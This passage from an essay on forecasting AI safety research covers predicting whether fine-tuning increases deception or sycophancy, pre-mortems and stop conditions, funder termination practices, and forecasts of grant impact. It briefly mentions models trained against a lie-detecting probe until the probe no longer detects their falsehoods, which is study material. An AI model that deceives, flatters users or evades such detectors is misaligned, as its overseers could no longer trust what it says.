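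By 2026, researchers could predict many results of this kind. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, compiled over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested forecasters on the five strongest models, using datasets the forecasters hadn't seen. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, they would rate the first as riskier only 48–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

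Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the forecast into parts. A language model read the training data and scored how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those scores with how often that failure had occurred in earlier training runs and how often the model being trained already showed it. This method ranked such pairs correctly 80% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.134. The failure increased in about 22% of test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.17.

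GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same information but not the formula, ranked the cases almost as well, at 79%. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22%. Its probabilities were inaccurate even though it ranked the cases by risk fairly well, so a team that uses a model's forecasts should check them against the team's own past results.

Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. Their method has also been tested only on fine-tuning with small datasets. The two invented researchers could learn little from it about whether their probe will transfer.

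### Is a predictable experiment worth less?

Researchers learn less from an experiment when they can confidently predict its result. If they are 99% sure of the result, seeing it will rarely change their minds, but if they think two results are equally likely, either one will change their minds a good deal. This is a reason to prefer experiments with uncertain results, though an experiment's value also depends on what people will do with the result.

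Suppose a company is 95% sure that a safeguard works, and a $10,000 test would reveal a failure that would otherwise cost $1 million. The safeguard will very probably pass, but the test saves $50,000 on average, five times its cost. By contrast, an experiment with a 50% chance of success is worth little if its result won't change what anyone does.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. If one researcher is 90% sure that a probe will transfer and another is 90% sure that it won't, each may think the experiment is unnecessary, but running it would settle their disagreement. Asking several people for forecasts before a run takes little effort and can reveal such disagreements.

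A funder who supported only predictable experiments would miss discoveries like emergent misalignment. Some predictable experiments are still worth funding, because safety research aims partly to make models' behaviour predictable. Betley and colleagues conclude in their slides on emergent misalignment that "We should not be surprised by our models in this way". If researchers correctly predict ten new training results, together those results are evidence that the researchers understand the training process, even if each one is dull.

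### Writing the forecast down

Before each important run, a team should write down the result and effect size it expects, and what result would change its plan. For the transfer step, the two invented researchers might write the following.

| Question | Forecast for the invented transfer step |
|---|---|
| What do we expect? | The probe will correctly sort 75% of the large model's answers into true and false, where guessing would give 50% |
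| How sure are we of the size? | 80% sure that accuracy will be between 60% and 90% |
| What counts as success? | At least 75%, which has a 50% chance |
| What would change the plan? | Below 75%, skip the baselines and write up the failure; above 90%, first check whether test answers leaked into the training data |

The last entry covers surprisingly good results as well as bad ones. Without it, the researchers would probably look hard for mistakes after a disappointing result and accept an impressive one too readily.

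The test also has to measure accuracy precisely enough for these decisions to be reliable. The 100 test answers from the quick early trial would be too few, because a probe that scored 70% on them could still have a true accuracy above the 75% threshold. With 1,000 answers, the measured accuracy would usually be off by less than 3 percentage points.

Each researcher should make a forecast before hearing the other's, as Kahneman had his textbook team do. If they also ask a language model for a forecast, they should give it the code and the log of earlier runs, and write their own forecasts before reading its answer. They should save all the forecasts with a date, somewhere nobody can edit them unnoticed.

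Before their study, Si and colleagues registered a prediction that finished projects based on people's ideas would get different scores from those based on AI ideas. When they treated each review as a separate data point, people's ideas scored significantly higher on most measures, but when they averaged the reviews for each project, no difference was significant. They therefore reported that they couldn't confirm their prediction.

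## Running a pre-mortem and setting stop conditions

Written forecasts cover only the questions a team thinks to ask. As the student studies showed, people predicting their own work rarely think about what might go wrong, and those who foresee a problem may keep it to themselves. A pre-mortem is meant to help with both. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and everyone writes down why. The team can then turn the most serious reasons into stop conditions, which are results or dates set in advance at which the project ends or changes course.

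### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein invented the pre-mortem more than 30 years ago. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) argues that too many people hold back their doubts during planning. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed, so finding faults becomes the task and people can do it without seeming disloyal.

McDermott (2023), of the research organisation MITRE, saw Klein demonstrate at a 2022 class how people keep doubts to themselves. Klein showed the audience an agenda with some odd features and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands went up.

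McDermott describes a version of the exercise that takes under 30 minutes, and the Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* allows about an hour. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes sessions of about three hours in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The table combines Klein's steps with the shortest and longest of these timings.

| Step | Who speaks | Time |
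|---|---|---|
| Explain the plan | The project manager or another senior member | Before the exercise |
| Announce that the project has failed completely, without saying why | The leader | About a minute |
| Write down reasons for the failure | Nobody | 2 minutes in the short version, up to 20 in the long one |
| Read out the reasons | The project manager first, then each person in turn, one new reason at a time | Until the lists run out |
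| Suggest remedies | Everyone | 2 minutes of writing in the short version, about an hour in the long one |
| Revise the plan | Nobody; the project manager works from the list | After the session |

The silence keeps the most talkative people from steering everyone else, and reading one reason at a time keeps the first speaker from using up the whole list. Klein doesn't explain why the project manager goes first, but a manager who has just read out a weakness in the plan would find it hard to object when others do the same. McDermott rejects answers such as "budget" or "time" and asks for specific reasons, which are much easier to test.

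The two invented researchers invite a colleague from another team, because two people who wrote a plan together may have the same blind spots. The research lead announces that the project is over and has produced nothing worth publishing. After three minutes of writing, she reads out her first reason, that the dataset's labels were unreliable. The colleague says that the probe learned to recognise long answers instead of false ones. The second researcher says that he left in week 9 for a job at an AI company. He has applied for such a job but had not mentioned it before the exercise.

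In the next round, participants add that the GPUs came too late, that the probe didn't transfer to the large model, and that asking the model directly worked just as well. The whole session takes 25 minutes.

### What the experiments measured

The best-known evidence for pre-mortems comes from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein writes that they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

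Collins's *The premortem* describes the 1989 result differently. People who imagined an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen, but Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reasons. On this account, the 30% figure is real, but Klein added the word "correctly". His claim has spread anyway. For example, EFCOG cites his article when it tells its members that the technique improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

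A pre-mortem doesn't always even increase the number of reasons people give. Researchers at Michigan Technological University asked 72 people from university organisations to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a pre-mortem or a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons, but not significantly different numbers of them. In a further experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem did produce more reasons.

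A long list of possible failures isn't necessarily better. One theory in psychology is that people judge partly by how easily reasons come to mind, so someone who struggles to think of twelve ways to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely.

EFCOG reports that teams listed 1,232 risks in 39 pre-mortems at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, or about 32 per pre-mortem. On the projects that later compiled a formal register of risks, 74% of the entries came from the pre-mortem. But later reviews only added risks the pre-mortem had missed, so another method might have contributed as large a share if the teams had used it first. EFCOG doesn't report how many of the risks came true.

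The closest test of whether people find the *right* reasons is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins describes. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, based on a real project, to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a pre-mortem and others brainstormed. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting surprises that the planners of the real project had missed. This is encouraging, but there were only about 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on the same case.

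The evidence that pre-mortems lower confidence is stronger. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott got a similar result in *Premortem*, where 53 students assessed a plan for a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

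In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between people who did the exercise in a group and those who did it alone. If that holds, a two-person team may not need to gather a larger group, but an experiment this small would probably have detected only a large difference.

Lowering confidence improves a forecast only if confidence was too high. The two invented researchers give themselves a 25% chance of the full result. If that is right and the exercise lowers their estimate to 10%, their forecast has got worse. The student experiments couldn't show whether forecasts became more accurate, because nobody carried out the plans. The drop in confidence may also be temporary. In the flu experiment, confidence went back up when the students thought of solutions, and it rose most after the pre-mortem. A team should therefore record its forecast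 before the session and again at the end to see whether the exercise changed it.

Whether pre-mortems make projects go better matters most, and the largest set of studies is discouraging. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer had 2,345 people predict basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solve anagrams. Pre-mortems again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and people who did them did no more to improve their results than those in the other groups.

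A small field experiment had more positive results. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets worked through six short exercises, using a quick pre-mortem for half and their usual planning method for the rest. *Premortem light* reports that with the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, and got stuck on one approach less often, without taking longer overall.

Pre-mortems therefore quite reliably lower confidence and sometimes produce more or better reasons, but the evidence that they improve results comes mainly from cadets doing tasks much shorter than a research project. None of these experiments tested whether pre-mortems make forecasts of research projects more accurate. A team doesn't need strong evidence to try one, because it takes only half an hour and might show that a colleague could leave. But having held a pre-mortem isn't enough reason for a funder to trust the team's timeline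 more.

### From a reason to a stop condition

To identify which reasons for failure matter most, the Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* suggests scoring each one from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for impact, then adding the two scores. But adding gives a near-certain nuisance (10 + 1) the same score as a very unlikely disaster (1 + 10). The guide also says to discard anything the team can't control. That makes sense when the aim is to find remedies, but these events still belong in the forecast.

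A better method is for the researchers to estimate, for each reason, the chance that it will happen and the chance that it would then prevent the full result. The Uncertainty Project suggests a small Delphi round for this step, in which people typically make estimates separately, see one another's answers and estimate again. Suppose the invented team puts the chance that a researcher leaves at 15%, and the chance that this would prevent the full result at two in three. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of losing the full result for that reason. If the GPUs have a 20% chance of arriving late, and a delay has a one-in-four chance of preventing the full result, the same calculation gives 5%. The original plan included neither risk, so if they are independent, the chance of the full result falls from about 25% to about 22%.

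The other four reasons don't lower the forecast further, because the steps' percentages already account for those failures. For example, the dataset step had a 10% chance of failing, mainly because the labels could be unreliable. If the discussion convinces the researchers that a step is riskier than they thought, they should change that step's percentage.

Each reason then gets a quick test and a stop condition. For technical failures, the table gives the chance of each one if the project reaches the stage where it could occur.

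| Why the invented project failed | Chance | Cheap test | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels were unreliable | 10% | Two people label the same 200 answers separately in week 1 | If they still agree on fewer than 90% of labels by week 6, stop |
| The probe recognised long answers, not false ones | 10% | Try it on true and false answers of equal length | If no probe exceeds 65% accuracy on these by week 10, write up the failure |
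| The probe didn't transfer | 50% | Try a rough probe on the large model in week 1 | If accuracy is below 75%, or there is no result by week 21, skip the baselines and write up |
| Asking the model worked just as well | 15% | Ask it about the 200 answers in week 1 | If it gets 95% right, find harder questions before continuing |
| The GPUs came too late | 20% | Submit a small job and time the wait | If GPUs aren't confirmed by week 10, rent them elsewhere or use a smaller model |
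| A researcher left | 15% | Ask everyone about their plans now | If anyone gives notice, agree a smaller project with the funder within two weeks |

The deadlines in weeks 6, 10 and 21 come from the team's ranges for how long each step will take. If the steps succeed, about 80% of simulated runs meet each deadline. The original plan had the transfer finished in week 13, but that happens in only about 4% of simulated runs. A stop condition in week 13 would therefore end almost every project over an ordinary delay.

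These dates assume the funder has agreed to the longer plan. If the money runs out in week 26, the researchers have to stop experimenting by week 18 to leave eight weeks for the write-up, and about half the runs won't have a transfer result by then. They would do better to find this out before they start.

A pre-mortem can also lead a team to make its project too safe. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used the exercise in government, warn that participants may water down a plan to minimise every risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. The invented researchers could remove their biggest risk by dropping the large model, but they would lose the result that would make the project most useful.

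### What happens when funders can end projects

Most public funders make a grant and then leave the researchers alone. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology, can change a project's budget, deadline or milestones while it is running, or end it early. Its staff review each project every quarter and rate it green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover.

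Even with these powers, ARPA-E rarely ends projects early. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a 2017 National Academies assessment, reports that the agency ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. Of those 25, 22 were rated red when they ended. Across the agency's projects, 39% had at least one red quarter. If the same share applied to the 440, about 170 were red at some point, and ARPA-E ended roughly one in eight of those early, probably for poor performance.

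After a red quarter, a project had a 34% chance of being rated yellow or green in the next one. A rule that ended every project at its first red rating would have ended many whose ratings later improved. Staff added or removed milestones in at least 45% of projects, so some ratings may have improved because the targets became easier. The 34% also covers only projects that staff chose to continue, and the ones they ended might have recovered less often.

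ARPA-E has no fixed rule for ending a project. The National Academies point out that a rule such as "two red quarters in a row" could force staff to end a project because its lead researcher was briefly ill. Without such a rule, staff can consider why a project missed its target, but they can also postpone an unpleasant decision. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E expanded budgets and timelines more often than it cut them. On average, projects gained $200,000 and half a year.

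Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. Staff may have correctly cut the weakest projects, or the cuts may have left useful work unfinished. To tell which, we would need to know what the cut projects would have produced with their full funding.

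Goldstein and Kearney conclude that actively managing projects can make public research funding more productive, if the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start. That is plausible, but these three publications are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because Goldstein and Kearney analysed ARPA-E's data for the National Academies and co-wrote the paper with Azoulay, who sat on its committee.

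Structural biology offers a much larger record of how researchers divide their effort. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied laboratories that the US National Institutes of Health paid to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each of the 335,553 proteins was a separate project. About 98% of experimental trials failed. The laboratories gave 71% of the projects only one trial, and fewer than 4% got more than ten.

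Zhuo modelled the four largest laboratories as if they scored each protein by its expected payoff, plus a bonus for how little they knew about it. The bonus shrank with every trial. In a simulation where the laboratories ignored the bonus and always chose the protein with the highest expected payoff at the time, they published 51% fewer structures and got 57% fewer citations.

This is evidence for trying many uncertain projects, which is possible only if researchers don't spend too long on each. It is weaker evidence about when to abandon work in progress, because Zhuo assumes that laboratories never ended a trial before it failed. When 98% of trials fail, one more failure also reveals little about a particular protein. The laboratories could move on because they had many other proteins to try. A funder with 50 applications also has many alternatives, but two researchers with one grant do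 not.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Suppose the probe reaches 68% accuracy on the large model in week 13, short of the 75% it needed. The researchers want four more weeks to try reading a different part of the model. They have already spent about $70,000, excluding compute. Continuing because of that money would be the sunk-cost fallacy, since it is gone whether they continue or not. They should consider only what another attempt would cost and achieve.

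At about $5,400 a week, the attempt costs $21,600. It has a 20% chance of working, and if it does, the comparison with baselines will take another five weeks and cost $27,000. Leaving out compute, the expected cost is $21,600 plus 20% of $27,000, which also comes to $27,000. The comparison has a 70% chance of success, so the chance of the full result is 14%, and the expected cost per full result is about $190,000. A new grant like the original one costs $150,000 for a 25% chance, or $600,000 per full result.

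Stopping at 68% would therefore be a mistake. The attempt is worth making because the team has already built the dataset and the probe, while a new project would have to start from nothing. An outsider might mistake continuing for the sunk-cost fallacy.

The calculation depends heavily on the 20% estimate, which comes from people who want to continue. The attempt breaks even at a chance of about 5.5%, and if the true chance is 3%, it costs nearly $1.1 million per full result. After every failure, the researchers can argue that another attempt is cheap compared with starting again, and they may be right about the cost while greatly overestimating the chance of success.

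The researchers could deal with this by changing their stop condition before the project starts. If the probe scores between 65% and 75%, they get one more four-week attempt. Any further attempt needs the agreement of someone outside the team, such as the colleague who joined the pre-mortem. That person could also make exceptions for events the rule doesn't cover, such as an illness, which keeps some of the flexibility that ARPA-E's staff have.

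Strict stopping rules may also discourage ambitious work. The economist Gustavo Manso, whose research the National Academies cite, argues that firm rules for ending failed projects suit small improvements to known methods, while finding new methods requires patience with early failures. Azoulay and colleagues describe a comparison that fits this view, in which scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who can change direction freely, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose NIH grants had predefined aims.

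Researchers who are free to change direction can also drop a failing idea, and they have little reason to defend it if they keep their salaries. This suggests that a stop condition should end the line of work, while funding for the researchers continues for a while.

### Making it safe to stop

Under many grants, researchers lose money if they stop early. If the transfer fails in week 13 and the funder ends the grant immediately, the hypothetical researchers would lose about $70,000, most of it their own pay. Most people in that position would find a reason to try again.

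The funder could instead promise to pay for the eight-week write-up and four weeks of planning a new project. This would cost about $65,000, so the funder would save only about $5,000 on salaries, plus the $12,500 set aside for final runs on the large model. The larger benefits are that other teams can read about the failure in week 21 instead of week 26, and the researchers spend four weeks on a new idea instead of five comparing a failed probe with baselines. The payment could tempt a team to give up too soon, so it should depend on meeting a stop condition that both sides agreed on in advance.

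The decision has to be quick, as with compute released in stages. The funder could say in the grant agreement that the project stops when the condition is met, unless the outside colleague approves an extension within a week.

If a funder uses the reasons for failure listed in a pre-mortem to reject or cut a project, the next team will leave out the serious ones. Miller and Rosenblum worried that their results might leak and undermine support for a strategy, so they kept no written record. A research team needs some record, or nobody can check whether it kept to its stop conditions. The project's two researchers could keep the reasons private, including the news about the job application, and send the funder only the tests, thresholds and dates.

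Finally, researchers will worry that stopping early will hurt their next application. A funder can promise that stopping on an agreed condition won't count against them, and can record unspent money as a saving, as when two ACX grantees returned their grants. Researchers will probably believe the promise only after they see the funder give a second grant to a team that stopped early.

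## Forecasting impact and comparing proposals

The invented team's stop conditions depend on whether the probe works, but not on whether anyone will use it or whether using it would make AI systems safer. A funder choosing between proposals has to forecast all three, often from a few pages of text and years before anyone can know the answers.

### Why impact is the hardest of the four forecasts

A team usually finds out within a year or so whether it finished on time, kept to its compute budget and got its result. Impact can take far longer to appear and can come from a use nobody planned. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of research on mRNA vaccines for cancer, which the European Research Council funded years before the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists quickly adapted the work to the new disease, but reviewers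 of the original proposals could not have counted on that.

Credit for impact is also hard to assign. If a company adopts the invented probe, some of the credit belongs to the people who developed earlier probes, released the large model and built the probe into a product. A funder can avoid dividing up the credit by estimating its grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. But if the grant and the released model were both necessary, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole benefit, so adding the two would count that benefit twice.

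A few projects usually produce most of the value, so a forecast that is right about the typical project can be badly wrong about the total. Some projects also do harm. A company might trust the invented probe, skip other tests and release a model whose falsehoods the probe misses. Developers might also train a model against the probe until the probe no longer detects anything, even though the model is as unreliable as before. In both cases, the probe would be widely used but do more harm than good.

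### Papers, citations, uptake and expert ratings

Because impact is so hard to observe, funders measure something else that they hope goes with it.

| Proxy | What it would show about the invented probe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | The team finished something worth writing up | The paper may report that the probe failed, or nobody may read it |
| Citations | Other researchers noticed the work | They may cite it as a weak baseline, and companies can use it without citing it |
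| Uptake | Someone outside the team relied on it | The use may be secret, brief or harmful |
| Expert ratings | Specialists think it is valuable | Specialists disagree, and may favour work close to their own |

Citations are easy to count but also easy to inflate. *Supporting grant reviewers* notes that researchers can raise their h-index with a few targeted self-citations. Citations can also bias expert ratings. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* points out that researchers' careers depend partly on how often others cite them, which gives reviewers a reason to favour papers that cite their work.

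Expert ratings cost more, too. The Unjournal, which pays specialists to evaluate research, spends about $1,700 on each paper, usually for two evaluations and their management. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* warns that even these carefully chosen experts don't provide a "ground truth" about quality. In a preliminary test on 55 papers, an OpenAI model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the experts' ratings. Reviewers can agree about a project's faults and still disagree about how much they matter. The model seemed to find most of the faults that the experts found in a paper on forest regeneration, but it put the paper at the 87th percentile and the experts put it at the 50th.

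Uptake is the best of the four for the invented probe, because the probe can't make a model safer unless someone uses it. Uptake would be a worse choice for a theoretical project whose first users may be other theorists ten years later.

### How well reviewers predict later results

The largest body of evidence on expert review comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives each application a percentile score where 0 is best. In a 2015 analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants, as summarised by Gigerenzer and colleagues, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

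Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Given one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the scores would identify the more cited grant only 54% of the time. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

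The two analyses disagree mainly because they cover different ranges of scores. The first included grants with scores worse than 40, which the NIH would now reject, since its cut-off is seldom above 20 and sometimes close to 10. Reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones, but they rank the strong ones poorly, apart from the few with scores of 2 or better.

The analyses also measured different things. Even in the narrower range, a score ten points worse went with about 96 fewer citations on average, which is a lot when the median grant has about 128. But citations vary so much between grants that the score does little to predict how many any one grant will get. An agency with thousands of grants can still benefit from this weak tendency, but a funder can't rely on it to choose between two good proposals. The Alignment Project also had to turn down most applicants, so if its reviewers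 are like the NIH's, many of its final choices were close to guesses.

Both analyses left out rejected applications, because nobody can see what an unfunded project would have achieved. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this problem by studying papers, which can still be cited after a rejection. The study covered 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have given an average citation rank 6.6 percentile points above that of a lottery. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did would have been no better than a lottery.

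This is some evidence against letting one enthusiast overrule a panel, as a Danish foundation has allowed since 2017. It may also be a reason for caution about regranting programmes like Manifund's, where a single expert can fund a project. But Wang measured average citations, so a lone enthusiast could still be better at spotting a rare breakthrough. The reviewers also judged finished papers, which is easier than judging plans. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the papers.

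Part of the problem is that reviewers disagree with one another. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants could have missed out if different reviewers had read them. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 2,267 British applications, where the average correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.24. The best of six language models had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, so it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. These were fairly small models that could run offline, and newer ones may do better. But a model that perfectly imitated the reviewers would predict results as poorly as they do.

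Reviewers also seem to dislike risk, even when funders say they want it. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 cycles of NIH grants and found that the agency renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. A single overall score makes this aversion hard to correct, because a low score could mean that a project is unlikely to work or that it wouldn't matter if it did.

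### Forecasting probability and value separately

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation, has proposed that reviewers forecast a project's probability of success and its value separately. The method, described by Wu and Dworkin in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, starts with a short list of outcomes that the project might achieve. For each outcome, reviewers estimate the probability that it happens with the grant, the probability that it happens without it, and its scientific and social value. Multiplying probability by value gives the expected value.

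Many projects have milestones that build on each other. If the first has value *u*₁ and probability *p*₁, and the second has value *u*₂, which includes the value of the first, and probability *p*₂, then:

$$\text{expected value} = u_1 p_1 + (u_2 - u_1)\,p_2$$

Reviewers score value from 1 to 10, and each extra point represents a doubling of value, so an 8 represents eight times the value of a 5. Wu and Dworkin chose this scale because a few research projects have far more impact than the rest, and an ordinary scale leaves little room for them at the top.

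FAS tried the method in late 2023 on five proposals in the life sciences, with two milestones each. Wu (2024), in *Predicting Progress*, reports 19 completed reviews. Reviewers had to assume that each project would get $50 million over five years. For one proposal, they gave the first milestone an 88% chance and the second, more ambitious one 36%. Their value scores, after averaging the scientific and social value, work out at about 49 units for the first milestone and 246 for the second. The expected value is:

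$$49 \times 0.88 + (246 - 49) \times 0.36 \approx 114$$

The step from the first milestone to the second accounts for 62% of that total, even though it will probably fail. If the same scores were on a linear scale, where each point adds the same amount, the step would account for only about 19%. The method can therefore make a risky project look much better, but much of the improvement comes from the choice of scale. Someone who thinks each point should raise the value by 50% instead of doubling it would get a different result, and the pilot has no data that could settle which is right.

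Most reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing. Several said it made them stop confusing "can it occur?" with "will it matter?" Reviewers also found loopholes in vaguely worded milestones, which a team could meet without achieving what was intended. Such loopholes make success more likely but less valuable. Wu concludes that applicants shouldn't write their milestones alone.

The pilot can't show whether the forecasts are accurate, because the milestones are due by the end of 2030 and a panel will judge their impact in 2032. FAS also had no money to give, so the projects may never happen. Wu lists reduced bias against risk as one of the method's strengths, but the pilot had no control group to test this.

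*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) is a larger, registered field experiment with 532 pairs of reviewers and proposals. For each proposal, three reviewers use the funder's standard form and a fourth first estimates the value and likelihood of each outcome. The experiment was due to end in December 2025, and its registry entry lists no results. It will compare scores, which can show whether reviewers favour different projects when they use the new form, but not whether those projects turn out better.

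AI safety funders would have to change two features of the pilot. Its lowest score means "None or negative", so a harmless failure and a disaster get the same score, which the formula converts into a small positive value. Funders would need to allow values below zero. FAS also assumed that none of the outcomes would happen without the grant. That may be reasonable for a $50 million project that nobody else wants to fund, but an AI safety proposal often has several possible funders and rival teams.

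### FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

In August 2026, the company FutureSearch tried to forecast how donations would affect real AI safety proposals, including what other funders would do. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 proposals that were open at the end of July, with requests from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each proposal, the company's AI system forecast the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. On average, the system ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal.

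A project counts as successful if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider takes a publicly documented action that requires significant effort or resources and is based on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. Passing citations and attention on social media don't count. FutureSearch set a specific test for each project and left out projects that didn't suit the forecasting question, such as a community space.

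The forecast for no donation includes the possibility that other donors will fund the project, so the difference between it and the forecast for full funding is an estimate of the donation's counterfactual effect. The table shows eight of the 18 proposals, with the cost per percentage point gained.

| Proposal | What has to happen by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance with full request | Cost per point |
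|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Understanding Trust (Abram Demski) | Two safety groups adopt the research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | $13,000 |
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers outside the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | $37,000 |
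| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses or formally cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | $154,000 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |

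A $50,000 gift to AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, adds 10 percentage points of probability. A $589,000 gift to Timaeus, an alignment research group, adds 3. The first gift adds about 39 times as much per dollar.

That doesn't make AI Safety Camp the better project, and FutureSearch warns that the order of its table doesn't imply worthiness. It explains that Timaeus has merged into Resolution, a new and much larger alignment non-profit, so the work will probably go ahead whatever one donor does. The small gain from a gift to Timaeus reflects the group's other funding, not the quality of its research. The two gifts would be equally good if other groups' use of Timaeus's methods were 39 times as valuable as their adoption of two of the camp's outputs.

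The tests also differ in how well they fit each project. The test for AI Safety Camp excludes hiring, although training people who later get jobs in the field may be the camp's main benefit. With the same plans, the camp could have scored higher or lower on a different test. Its high rate also depends on a small funding request, which magnifies errors in the estimated gain. If the true gain were 5 points instead of 10, the cost per point would double.

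Comparing proposals only at their full requests can also lead a donor to miss the best option. FutureSearch estimated that ControlAI would have a 54% chance of success with $250,000, a quarter of its request. That money would add 15 percentage points at about $17,000 each, while the remaining $750,000 would add 16 more at about $47,000 each. A donor with $1 million might therefore do better by giving several groups part of what they ask for.

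None of these forecasts has resolved, and none has to until the end of 2028. FutureSearch sells the tool, so it has a reason to present the results favourably. It says the tool has beaten the leading general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions, but those were its own tests. Success on those questions also may not carry over to predicting whether a safety group will adopt someone's research.

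FutureSearch also gave three of the questions to the coding agent Claude Code. Claude forecast a higher chance of success without a donation for all three organizations: 25% for Transluce (FutureSearch forecast 21%), 55% for ControlAI (39%), and 28% for the GPAI Policy Lab (11%). Each agent found things the other missed. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which was too high under the rules of the question, but it also found that the head of the GPAI Policy Lab sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, and that enforcement of the relevant rules began in August 2026, which could create demand for the lab's work.

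The 17-point gap for the GPAI Policy Lab is larger than the 16 points that the full $2.47 million was supposed to add. A gap this large is a reason to treat an estimated gain of 3 or even 10 points as very uncertain, though it doesn't show a donor which forecast is better. A wrong baseline also doesn't prove that the estimated gain is wrong, since the baseline and the forecast with funding could be too low by the same amount.

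Waiting until 2028 will test only one of the two forecasts because, as Wu and Dworkin note, a project either gets the money or doesn't. If a donor pays for AI Safety Camp and other groups adopt its work, nobody will know whether they would have done so without the donation. A funder with many similar proposals could estimate the average effect of funding by choosing at random among those that pass review and following up both the funded and unfunded projects. New Zealand's Health Research Council runs such a lottery for one of its schemes, and Fang and colleagues suggest something similar for the NIH because its reviewers are poor at ranking the best applications.

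### When a 5% chance is worth funding

The two invented researchers can forecast uptake by adding one more step to their plan. Their original estimates give them a 25% chance of the full result. If there is then a 20% chance that an AI company or a government institute will adopt the probe, the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. With the lower figure of 22% from the pre-mortem, it would be about 4%.

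The one in five is a guess and may be too high. FutureSearch gave Transluce a 21% chance without a donation. FutureSearch's test is harder, because two organisations have to document using the tools, but Transluce is already well known and Anthropic has publicly mentioned using one of its tools. A new team with an unfamiliar probe is at a large disadvantage by comparison.

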